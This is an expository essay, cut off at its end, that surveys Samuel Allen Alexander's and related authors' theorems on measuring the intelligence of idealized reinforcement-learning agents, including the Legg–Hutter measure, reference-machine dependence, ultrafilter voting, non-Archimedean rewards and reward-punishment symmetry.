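# Samuel Allen Alexander on measuring the intelligence of idealized agents

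## The Legg–Hutter measure and its reference machine

Samuel Allen Alexander is a logician who has published theorems since 2019 on how one might measure the intelligence of idealized machines. He received his doctorate in mathematics from Ohio State University in 2013, according to his profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. His dissertation was *The theory of several knowing machines*. His papers on intelligence list the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission as his affiliation. Most of them appeared in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, at the annual AGI conferences (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine competent in all areas), or at CIFMA, a workshop on the foundations of cognition.

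Nobody could build the machines in these papers. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), for example, Alexander assumes that a machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows, because without such assumptions the arbitrariness of real knowledge would hide its structure. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), he borrows the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's comparison of the idealized machine to the frictionless plane in physics, a simplified case studied in the hope of later saying something about realistic ones.

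Alexander starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) surveys informal definitions, condenses them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns that phrase into a formula. In much of his work, Alexander modifies the formula, replaces it, or examines what it leaves undetermined.

### Agents and environments

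The formula takes its setting from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An environment sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats forever. An agent, written π, is a function that takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. An environment, written μ, takes the history and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't specify how either works internally, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

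Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In each round the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. If the coins are fair, always guessing 1 is right half the time, and always guessing 2 is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent would work this out from the results. The agent isn't told the rules, so it can learn only from the history. The reward determines which ways of behaving are better than others.

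Legg and Hutter score an agent in one environment by its expected total reward, V(π,μ). In an endless game, the total can be infinite. Reinforcement learning usually avoids this by discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because the factor is a free parameter that determines how far ahead an agent should plan. At a factor of 0.95, for example, an agent hardly looks beyond 20 steps. Instead, they admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The coin game qualifies if the prize in round k is cut to 2^(−k), since the prizes then sum to 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 has V = 1/2, and an agent that always guesses 2 has V = 1/4.

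### The formula

The Legg–Hutter intelligence of an agent combines its scores in all environments of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward stays within 1. V(π,μ) is how well the agent π does in μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to that performance.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long string of random digits typically has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. No program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

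Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal positive weights would have an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Consider an agent that has seen 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule "add two" gives 10 as the next number, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They argue that an intelligent agent will predict 10, and that a measure of intelligence should reward that choice on average, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Weighting environments by simplicity does this. Simplicity is different from ease, since an environment can have an elaborate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but trivially easy.

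The resulting ranking is mostly the one you would want. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among very many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action followed which observation, and the resulting reward, scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with the history, then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

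Υ is not computable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which of those would ever produce an answer. Legg and Hutter accept this and present Υ as a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of checks can confirm either. They suggest approximating the score by running an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Joel Veness pursued this idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they say the original measure's major downside is that it is unsuitable for real agents.

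### What the reference machine decides

A program's length depends on the programming language, so the formula requires a reference machine, a particular universal Turing machine (an abstract computer that can run any program). K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on that machine. Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as harmless because of an invariance theorem. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines increases an object's complexity by at most the length of that program, which is the same for all objects.

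The invariance theorem protects a measure of intelligence less than it might seem to. The measure weights each environment by 2^−K, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so adding ten bits to K divides the weight by 1,024. Switching reference machines can also change the weights of different environments by different factors, because the theorem only limits how much each complexity can change.

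A ranking can reverse even in a toy example with two environments. Environment L gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that always goes left, and otherwise nothing. Environment R does the same for an agent that always goes right. Suppose K(L) = 1 and K(R) = 3 on one reference machine.

| | Weight of L | Weight of R | "Left" agent | "Right" agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K(L) = 1, K(R) = 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
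| K(L) = 3, K(R) = 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

On the first machine, the "left" agent is four times as intelligent as the "right" agent. A machine that swaps the two complexities reverses this, though each complexity changes by no more than two bits. Adding the environments left out of the toy example could not restore the original order on the second machine. All the weights sum to at most 1, so the missing ones total at most 0.375, which is exactly the gap between the two agents and could at most produce a tie.

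Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They suggest restricting the choice to simple machines, and expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Two later results bear on how well this addresses the problem.

Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless one constrains the reference machine. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had already given the proof at the 2009 AGI conference, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. Pick any environment μ and any margin ε > 0, however small. Then there is a reference machine on which every agent π satisfies

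V(π,μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π,μ)/2 + ε.

In other words, the supposedly universal score is half the agent's score in the one environment you picked, give or take almost nothing.

The construction starts with any universal machine and an n large enough that 2^(−n) < ε. The new machine computes μ when it receives the one-digit program "1". When it receives n + 1 zeros followed by a program p, it runs p as the old machine would. If a program begins with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1, it never halts. The new machine is still universal, since it can do everything the old one could. But μ now has complexity 1 and weight 1/2, while every other environment needs a program that begins with n + 1 zeros, so their combined weight is at most 2^(−n). If μ is chess and n is 10, Υ becomes a chess rating with an error below 0.001. Deep Blue, which is near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's informal ranking,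 would then be near the top.

Hibbard still supported weighting environments. The same work contains a "no free lunch" theorem for environments that have finitely many internal states and never return to the same state. If all such environments of a given size count equally, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Learning doesn't help in that collection because the past carries no information about the future. A useful measure therefore has to favour some environments over others. Hibbard suggested writing them in an ordinary numerical programming language, which would favour environments that resemble the physical world. This constraint is sensible, but it involves a judgement about which world the agent should be good at.

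Leike and Hutter (2015), the second of whom had co-invented the measure, went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They work with universal mixtures. A universal mixture ξ combines all the environments in their class, giving each a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. Υ_ξ is the intelligence score that uses those weights, and changing ξ corresponds to changing the reference machine. (Their class of environments is slightly wider than the original one, and they discount rewards explicitly.) Their central theorem is that for any computable agent π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which π(h) is the only optimal action at every history h that is consistent with π and from which π's expected future reward under ξ exceeds ε.

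They call ξ′ a dogmatic prior. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. An agent that follows π therefore never sees evidence against this environment. By the theorem, following π is worth more than ε and deviating is worth less.

Several statements about intelligence scores follow:

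- For any computable agent π and any ε > 0, some mixture ξ′ gives π a score within ε of the highest score that any agent attains under ξ′.
- For any AIXI, meaning an agent that is optimal under some mixture ξ, and any ε > 0, some other mixture ξ′ gives it a score of at most ε, while the highest score under ξ′ is at least 1 − ε.

To prove the second result, it is enough to put weight 1 − ε on an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action matches AIXI's, and the maximum reward forever if it doesn't. The first result is perhaps stranger, since an agent that does nothing is computable and so comes out nearly as intelligent as any agent can be. The dogmatic prior does this by lowering the scores of agents that depart from idleness, not by raising the idle agent's own score, so "nearly the highest" need not mean close to 1.

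Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", but they prove this only for the case where every universal machine is admissible. Their machines are contrived, and they say that one should regard them as unnatural. However, nobody has a satisfactory account of "natural". Markus Müller tried to single out the simplest machines by asking how easily each one simulates the others, but this failed because the probability distribution he needed does not exist. Requiring short translation programs to and from some trusted machine still leaves the problem of explaining what makes that machine natural.

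Alexander has since tried both of the obvious approaches to this problem. He has looked for a reasonable constraint on the reference machine, namely a symmetry between reward and punishment, and he has replaced the weighted sum with ordinal numbers, growth rates or votes among environments.

### Recent responses

Other authors have recently questioned parts of the formula that don't depend on the choice of machine. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, support tying intelligence to performance across many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" too vague, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. The first objection seems only half fair, since Kolmogorov complexity is precise once the machine is fixed. The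 second is harder to answer, because although any weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero along an infinite list of environments, this does not show that program length is the right way to order the list.

In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Brendan McCane objects instead to the reward, which the Legg–Hutter framework takes as given from outside. McCane proposes deriving it from the environment through a quantity called intervention complexity, which depends on a chosen resource such as program length, running time or energy. The measure is computable in polynomial time if the resource is the number of actions, but it is uncomputable without an oracle if the resource is program length. The proposal therefore removes one arbitrary choice but requires another, although people can at least debate which resource matters more easily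 than which universal Turing machine to use.

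## Alternatives to a single real-number score

One way to avoid weighting environments is to compare agents two at a time instead of scoring them. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats each comparison as an election in which environments vote. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. To keep the mathematics simple, the paper assumes that agents and environments are deterministic and that every environment's total reward is finite whatever the agent does.

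### Letting environments vote

Performance in a single environment would be a poor measure of intelligence. For any environment and any agent A, there is an agent B that repeats the actions A takes there, whatever B observes. B earns exactly what A earns in that environment, so by this measure every agent would be exactly as intelligent as some agent that ignores its observations.

Combining the votes of many environments requires a rule, and Arrow's impossibility theorem limits the options. The theorem applies when finitely many voters rank at least three candidates, here "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". If the result respects unanimous preferences, and the group's choice between two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two, then some voter is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's. Here, a single environment would measure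 intelligence by itself.

Infinitely many voters escape this conclusion. The economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that the rules meeting Arrow's conditions then correspond to ultrafilters. If the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, an ultrafilter specifies which sets of voters are winning coalitions, under four conditions:

- The empty set does not win.
- A winning coalition still wins if more voters join it.
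- However the voters divide into two camps, one of the camps wins.
- If two coalitions both win, the voters who belong to both also form a winning coalition.

An ultrafilter is free if no voter can win alone, which rules out dictators. The condition about overlaps is less intuitive, and Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, illustrate it with an example in which the Dog party wins one year and the Cat party wins the next. Under this condition, the voters who switched from Dog to Cat are enough to win the third year's election on their own. Without it, A could beat B and B could beat C without A beating C.

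With eight voters, the conditions produce a dictator in three steps. First, if the voters are split into two groups of four, one group must win. Second, if the winning four are split into pairs, one pair must win. If the first pair doesn't win, the other six voters do, and the overlap between those six and the winning four is the second pair, which therefore wins. Third, splitting the winning pair in the same way leaves a single voter who wins alone. With infinitely many voters, the splitting can continue without ever reaching a single voter.

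Free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one. Given a free ultrafilter, agent A counts as more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning coalition under that ultrafilter. Any two agents are then comparable, and the comparisons are transitive. Arrow's theorem does not strictly force this solution, because it assumes that voters can vote in one election independently of how they vote in another, and environments cannot. Alexander concedes this but conjectures that the loophole would be hard to exploit.

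### Testing the election

Suppose agents A and B form a team. The team acts as both would until they first disagree, and after that follows one of them, chosen by any fixed rule based on the history. Alexander proves that the team always ties with A or with B. In some environments it behaves exactly as A does, and in the rest exactly as B does. One of these two sets of environments decides the comparison, and in that set the team earns the same as the agent it copies.

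This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is the ability to succeed in a wide range of environments. Suppose the even-numbered environments begin with an even observation and the odd-numbered ones with an odd observation. Agent A earns 1 in every even-numbered environment and 0 in the others, while agent B does the reverse. A team that uses the first observation to choose which agent to follow earns 1 everywhere. The team would have a higher Legg–Hutter score than either agent, since every environment has a positive weight, but in the election it only ties with one of them.

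Which one depends on the ultrafilter. Each free ultrafilter contains either the set of even numbers or the set of odd numbers, and both kinds exist, so A is more intelligent than B under some and less intelligent under others. Alexander points out that a contrived reference machine could also make the odd-numbered environments so complex that the team's Legg–Hutter score is almost the same as A's. That tie would only be approximate, whereas every free ultrafilter produces an exact one.

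The election also ignores the size of a win. Earning 10,000 more than B in some environment helps A no more than earning 0.00001 more. Alexander compares this with Elo chess ratings, which use only wins, draws and losses. He also notes that for every environment there is another that differs only in having rewards 10,000 times larger, and another with rewards 100,000 times smaller. This is a good reason not to compare raw margins, but it doesn't rule out comparing the share of the available reward that each agent collects. An agent that collects 99% is far ahead of one that collects 1% and only slightly ahead of one that collects 98%, and multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change that.

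Alexander's comparison ignores how much one agent outperforms another, which lets him prove a theorem about teams that follow their first member if the first observation is even and their second if it is odd. If A is more intelligent than A′, and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′. This could fail if margins counted. A might be slightly worse than A′ after an even first observation and far better after an odd one, while B is slightly worse than B′ after an odd one and far better after an even one. A and B would each beat their counterparts overall, but the team would use each of them only where it is slightly worse. Alexander leaves open whether Legg–Hutter scores have the property. His own example suggests that they don't, since an agent sees the first observation before it acts, so how well it does can depend on that observation.

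Perhaps the most serious difficulty with Alexander's alternative is that results in a finite set of environments never matter. Under a free ultrafilter no finite set can win, because the splitting argument would reduce it to a single winning voter, so the environments outside the set always win. You could change what two agents earn in the first trillion environments without changing which of them is more intelligent. Any test that people could run covers finitely many environments, so no test result could affect the comparison. Alexander complains that Legg–Hutter scores have the opposite bias, since almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits but performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score.

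Alexander anticipates some of these worries. He defends using infinitely many environments by pointing to Turing machines, which have unlimited memory and time. Without them, computer science would be full of arbitrary decisions about how much memory a computer has. For readers who may doubt that environments that will never exist should count, he gives the example of a chess champion on the sinking Titanic, who will never play again but whose skill arguably still counts towards intelligence.

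Alexander defends the arbitrary choice of ultrafilter by saying that unavoidable arbitrary choices belong in an explicit parameter, and that different choices may capture different kinds of intelligence. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but the reference machine is also an explicit parameter, and people can write one down, which they can't do with the ultrafilter. Alexander accepts that his comparisons are no use for concrete calculation, and hopes instead that theorems like the ones about teams will suggest questions to ask about other measures.

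### The Archimedean trap

The election ranks agents without assigning them numbers. Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that the real numbers are unsuitable for measuring some things. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough steps of a fixed positive size will pass any given number. He generalises this property to things that cannot be added or multiplied.

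For a fixed positive number r, a real number x is called significantly less than y if x ≤ y − r. If each number in an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … is significantly less than the next, then for any real number y, some xᵢ is significantly greater than y. This is because the sequence rises by at least i × r after i steps, so it eventually exceeds any bound.

Suppose some items in a collection are significantly less than others, in whatever sense suits them. In Alexander's terms, a real-valued function f accurately measures the collection if there is a fixed gap r > 0 such that x is significantly less than y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r. No such function exists if the collection contains an endless sequence x₀, x₁, …, each significantly less than the next, and an item y that none of them significantly exceeds. The values f(x₀), f(x₁), … would rise by at least r each time, so some f(xᵢ) would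 exceed f(y) by at least r. That would make xᵢ significantly greater than y, which contradicts the choice of y.

Algorithms ordered by running time are one such collection. Algorithms whose running times grow like n, n², n³ and so on get slower without end, but an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is slower than all of them. Mathematical theories are another example. One can strengthen the axioms of arithmetic by adding the statement that they are consistent, and repeat this forever, but a further theory is stronger than every theory in the series. More speculatively, Alexander suggests that musical beauty and machine intelligence may have this structure.

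Real-number scores can put the sequence and y in the right order, but not with a fixed gap between successive scores. If the sequence scores 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … and y scores 1, the order is right, but the improvements shrink towards nothing, as Alexander observes. For some structures, real numbers can't represent even the order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the example of a square whose points are ordered by their first coordinate and, in case of a tie, by their second. Each vertical line would need its own stretch of the number line, and every such stretch contains a fraction, but there are more vertical lines than fractions. This problem doesn't arise for algorithms, written songs and theories, because they are all finite texts. There are only as many finite texts as whole numbers, and real numbers can always represent an order on a collection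 of that size.

The gaps matter in reinforcement learning because an agent adds up rewards and weighs them against each other. Alexander describes an environment with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th presses, and so on, and nothing on the presses in between. Any finite wait for an infinite reward is worthwhile, so the agent should keep pressing blue.

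Suppose the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000. After press 2^19, the next reward is 524,288 presses away, an average of about 1.9 per press, which still beats red. After press 2^20, the wait is 1,048,576 presses, the average falls to about 0.95, and red looks better from then on. A larger reward only postpones the switch, which comes after press 2^40 if the reward is a trillion.

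The designer could instead let the rewards grow, giving 1,000,000 × 2^j on press 2^j, so that blue always looks better. Alexander replies that this hard-codes the right answer into the reward, which is possible only because the environment is simple enough for us to understand completely. The reply is fair, but it changes the complaint, because it implies that real-valued rewards can produce the right behaviour here if somebody already knows what it is. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) notes that this holds more generally. If the goal is a fixed behaviour such as "always press blue", a reward of +1 for complying and −1 for anything else expresses it.

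Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories and prove that real-valued rewards can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An infinite reward violates continuity because any chance of receiving it, however slim, is better than a certain reward of 1, and no chance at all is worse.

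### Richer rewards

Alexander considers two kinds of remedy. One is preference-based learning, in which the agent learns which actions or sequences of actions are better than others and receives no numbers. This avoids the problem unless the system first converts the preferences into real-valued rewards.

The other remedy is a larger number system. Formal Laurent series are expressions such as 5ε⁻¹ − 2 + 3ε, where ε is infinitely small and ε⁻¹ infinitely large. The lowest power of ε on which two series differ determines which is larger. These series are fairly concrete, and they allow an infinitely negative reward for, say, a surgical robot that kills its patient. But they are also limited, because each of ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³, … is infinitely larger than the one before, and no Laurent series is larger than all of them. The strength of mathematical theories has no such limit, so Alexander thinks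 these rewards would still be too restrictive for AGI.

The hyperreal numbers go further, and their construction also uses a free ultrafilter. A hyperreal is an infinite sequence of real numbers, and two sequences count as the same number if they agree on a winning coalition of positions. One is larger than another if it is larger on a winning coalition, and addition and multiplication work position by position. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite hyperreal because it exceeds any given real number at all but finitely many positions, and a finite set is never a winning coalition. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is infinitely small for the same reason. Alexander later realised that his election had essentially reinvented this construction, since it lists each agent's total rewards in environments 0, 1, 2, … and compares the lists as hyperreals. Because nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter,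 he expects hyperreals to be useful for proving theorems but not as rewards in practice.

Alexander prefers the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway discovered while studying two-player games. They include all the systems above, and constructing them doesn't require an ultrafilter. Alexander still hesitates to call them practical, because all but the simplest would require sophisticated symbolic machinery.

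Shakerinava and colleagues offer a more modest fix for cases like the patient's death. They add one infinitely bad outcome to otherwise ordinary preferences and show that a reward with two entries is then enough. The agent first compares options by their probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and considers ordinary reward only to break ties. In finite environments with suitable discounting, some fixed policy is best from every starting point, as with ordinary rewards. They give no new learning algorithm and say the approach suits only goals that cannot be traded off.

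### From limited rewards to limited agents

Alexander concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not yield AGI. He argues that an AGI could at least attempt tasks with non-Archimedean rewards, and that real-valued rewards cannot express such tasks. The conclusion also needs the premise that an agent can learn to handle only tasks whose value its training rewards express exactly.

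That premise seems doubtful. People understand the two-button game and see that blue is the right choice, although presumably nobody has ever received an infinite reward. A designer could also use ordinary rewards to train an agent to follow instructions, and then explain the game to it in words. Alexander and Hibbard themselves assume that the AGIs they have in mind understand commands in everyday language and try to obey them. The designer would only have to tell such an agent that the blue button's reward is worth any wait.

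The argument does support the narrower claim that an agent that only maximises the sum of its rewards will get some tasks wrong if those rewards are fixed finite substitutes for infinite ones. This is a problem for reward designers, and may be a serious one in medicine, but it puts no general limit on what reinforcement learning can produce.

### Scoring predictors by growth rates

Alexander and Hibbard measure intelligence with a different non-Archimedean structure, the growth rates of functions. They start with a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see each other's choice. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor "learns" the evader if it matches every time from some round on.

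Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* describes the game as an arms race in computing resources. For any given limit on running time, some predictor can learn to predict every evader that stays within the limit, and there is also an evader that can escape every predictor within it. The winning predictor numbers all possible programs and, in round n, runs the first n of them under the time limit. It discards any program whose output has contradicted the evader's past choices, then predicts whatever the first remaining program would play next. Each wrong program can cause at most one mistake, because that mistake eliminates it. If the evader is a program that eventually stays within the limit, the predictor makes finitely many mistakes and then predicts every later choice correctly.

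In 2011 Hibbard turned this into a scale. He took a standard list of the primitive recursive functions (roughly, those a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start). For each level m, let f_m(k) be the largest value that any of the first m functions on the list takes on inputs up to k. The evaders at level m are those whose running time eventually stays below f_m, and a predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader. A predictor that learns all the evaders at every level scores infinity.

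Alexander and Hibbard argue that Hibbard's measure combines two separate ideas. It scores a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it learns to predict can grow, and it measures that growth by position on a particular list of functions. The list is somewhat arbitrary, so a difference of one point indicates little about how much harder the additional evaders are. Other ways of measuring growth give other scales.

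They also prove that real numbers are a poor choice for this purpose. Suppose a measure F has no upper limit and gives g a higher number than f whenever g eventually stays above f. Pick functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … with F(fₙ) > n, and let g(n) = f₀(n) + … + fₙ(n) + 1. Then g eventually stays above every one of them, so F(g) exceeds every whole number, which no real number does. As before, a bounded real score could still rank evaders' running times correctly, because evaders are programs, hence finite texts.

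Computer scientists usually describe growth with Big-O notation, in which a running time is O(n²) if it eventually stays below some constant multiple of n². The Big-O version gives a predictor a set of nested labels instead of a number. A predictor gets the label O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time is O(n²). The brute-force predictor with a time limit of n³ + 1 gets this label, since n³ eventually passes any constant multiple of n². It also gets O(n), because every running time that is O(n) is also O(n²). If it misses one evader that takes about 2ⁿ steps, it does not get O(2ⁿ).

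Big-Theta notation also requires the running time to stay above some constant multiple of n², so the label Θ(n²) concerns only evaders that are about that slow. This changes little in practice, because a faster evader can be slowed down without changing its choices. For familiar functions such as n², any predictor with the Theta label therefore also has the Big-O label.

| Way of measuring growth | What a predictor receives | Main drawback |
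|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's 2011 list | A whole number or infinity | Differences between scores mean little |
| Big-O or Big-Theta | A set of labels | No numerical score |
| Standard hierarchies of functions | An ordinal or infinity | All sufficiently strong predictors get infinity |
| Hyperreal numbers | A set of hyperreal lower bounds | Needs a free ultrafilter |
| Surreal numbers | One surreal number | Needs a free ultrafilter and another arbitrary choice |

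To apply this to an AGI, Alexander and Hibbard imagine ordering it to act as a predictor, then cutting off all its sensory input except the evader's digits. The AGI's level is the level of the predictor it becomes. They say that this only approximates its intelligence, and that one could equally use its chess rating. They favour the prediction game because prediction seems closely connected to intelligence and because there is no best predictor. Given any predictor, one can build another that learns the same evaders and at least one more.

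The brute-force predictor is a simple search with a time limit, and it can only play this game. A fast-growing limit could still lift it above an AGI that uses less computing time, so a high level may reflect a generous time limit and be weak evidence of general ability.

### Ranking on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the assumption behind most of these proposals that intelligences can be ranked on a single line. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight the great many kinds of goal and environment. One model might score a system at 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give it a very different score. The two philosophers expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy.

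A richer number system doesn't answer this objection, because the hyperreals, surreals and ordinals are all linearly ordered, and any single free ultrafilter makes every pair of agents comparable. Alexander has a partial reply. A different ultrafilter may rank the same two agents in the opposite order, so the whole family of comparisons doesn't commit him to a single linear ranking. The Big-O labels depart further from linear ranking, since nothing guarantees that one of two predictors will have every label the other has.

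The objection doesn't apply when agent A does at least as well as agent B in every environment and better in some, because no choice of positive weights can then put B ahead. But in most pairs, each agent probably does better than the other in some environments, and this rule would leave those pairs unranked.

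## How the reference machine decides an agent's score

The methods based on elections and growth rates both drop the weighted sum. With Marcus Hutter, Alexander kept the sum and looked for a principled way to restrict the reference machine. Rewards in the original framework lie between 0 and 1. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) first extends this range to include punishments, allowing any fraction between −1 and 1, as long as every agent's expected total exists and stays between −1 and 1. With punishments the total may not exist, since an environment that alternates between +1 and −1 forever has no total. An agent's score can now be negative, which seems right for an agent that reliably collects punishments.

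### Reversing every reward

The dual of a history h, written h⁻, is the same history with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent π does in any history what π would do in the dual history:

π⁻(a | h) = π(a | h⁻)

If π repeats the action that was last rewarded, π⁻ repeats the action that was last punished. The dual of an environment μ, written μ⁻, responds as μ would after the dual history, but with the sign of the reward reversed. If μ gives a reward of 1 for going left, μ⁻ gives −1.

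Suppose that π interacting with μ produces a history h with some probability. Then π⁻ interacting with μ⁻ produces h⁻ with exactly the same probability. This is trivially true of the empty history, and each further step preserves it, because π⁻ and μ⁻ treat the reversed history just as π and μ treat the original. Every total therefore changes sign, so V(π⁻,μ⁻) = −V(π,μ). Reversing signs twice changes nothing, so it follows that

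V(π⁻,μ) = −V(π,μ⁻).

A reference machine is symmetric if K(μ) = K(μ⁻) for every computable environment μ, which gives an environment and its dual equal weight. On such a machine,

Υ(π⁻) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π⁻,μ)
= −Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ⁻)
= −Σ 2^(−K(μ⁻)) V(π,μ⁻)
= −Υ(π).

The last step works because μ⁻ ranges over all the well-behaved environments when μ does. An agent and its dual therefore have opposite scores. If an agent is its own dual, its score equals its negative, so the score is 0.

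Every agent that ignores rewards is self-dual, since changing the signs of the rewards doesn't change what it does. An agent that responds to the size of rewards but not their sign is also self-dual. Deep Blue, for example, ignores rewards and chooses its moves from the board alone, so it scores 0 on every symmetric machine, the same as an agent that does nothing. Its wins bring rewards in the chess environment, but it plays just as well in the dual environment, where they bring punishments.

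Any reference machine can easily be made symmetric by defining a new programming language in which every program starts with one extra bit, read as POS or NEG. After POS, the rest of the program runs as before. After NEG, the machine reverses the rewards in the history before passing it to the program, then reverses the reward the program outputs. If p computes μ on the old machine, then POS p computes μ on the new one and NEG p computes μ⁻, and these two programs have the same length. The new complexity of μ is one more than the smaller of the old complexities of μ and μ⁻. (The program and the history arrive as a single string, so the machine needs a way to find where the history begins. Putting each history's code in brackets that appear nowhere inside it is enough.) Legg and Veness had used the same kind of first bit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, so that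 agents acting at random would score zero on their test.

### The case for symmetry

Alexander and Hutter argue that reinforcement learning treats positive numbers as good only by convention. Researchers in a parallel universe might count costs instead, and their field would be just as valid. A program that defines an environment should therefore specify which convention it uses, and the POS and NEG bits do this. They also argue that luck shouldn't count as intelligence. An agent that blindly repeats one action will do well in some environments, but on a symmetric machine its scores in the dual environments cancel this success. They offer symmetry as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question of what makes a reference machine desirable.

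The argument from convention seems the weaker of the two. One could relabel every reward as a penalty without changing anything, but it doesn't follow that an environment that punishes touching fire should count exactly as much as one that rewards it. On a symmetric machine, an agent gets no credit for already knowing to avoid fire. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure learning from rewards, but less so if, as Hibbard suggested, the machine should favour environments that resemble the physical world.

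Symmetry also leaves most of the arbitrariness in place. Suppose you apply the POS and NEG construction to Hibbard's contrived machine, on which chess has complexity 1. Chess and its dual then both have complexity 2 and weight 1/4, and all other environments together have almost no weight. The score still depends on a single game, but instead of rating the agent's chess, it now measures whether the agent can learn from its rewards whether to win or lose.

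Further symmetries would make the choice of reference machine less arbitrary. Alexander and Hutter leave a similar construction for renaming actions as an exercise. On a machine where swapping "left" and "right" never changes an environment's complexity, the "left" and "right" agents in the earlier example would have to score the same.

A negative score need not mean a lack of ability. Somebody who answers every question wrong in a true–false test presumably knows the answers as well as somebody who gets them all right. Alexander and Hutter therefore accept the absolute value of Υ as an equally valid measure. It measures how consistently an agent can push its total towards either extreme. You could even use an agent with a negative score by reversing the rewards it receives, which would give you the benefit of its dual, but you would first need to know the sign of its score. On some symmetric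 machines no program can compute the sign from the agent, because doing so would solve the halting problem (telling whether a given program ever stops). Alexander and Hutter leave open whether a program could do this on any symmetric machine.

### One asymmetric environment

Alexander later worked with Arthur Paul Pedersen of the City University of New York on machines whose symmetry fails in just one place. Alexander and Pedersen (2024), in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, start with a symmetric machine and any environment μ that is not its own dual. They build a new machine that accepts only these programs:

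- "1" computes μ.
- "01" computes μ⁻.
- "001" followed by a program p runs p as the old machine would.

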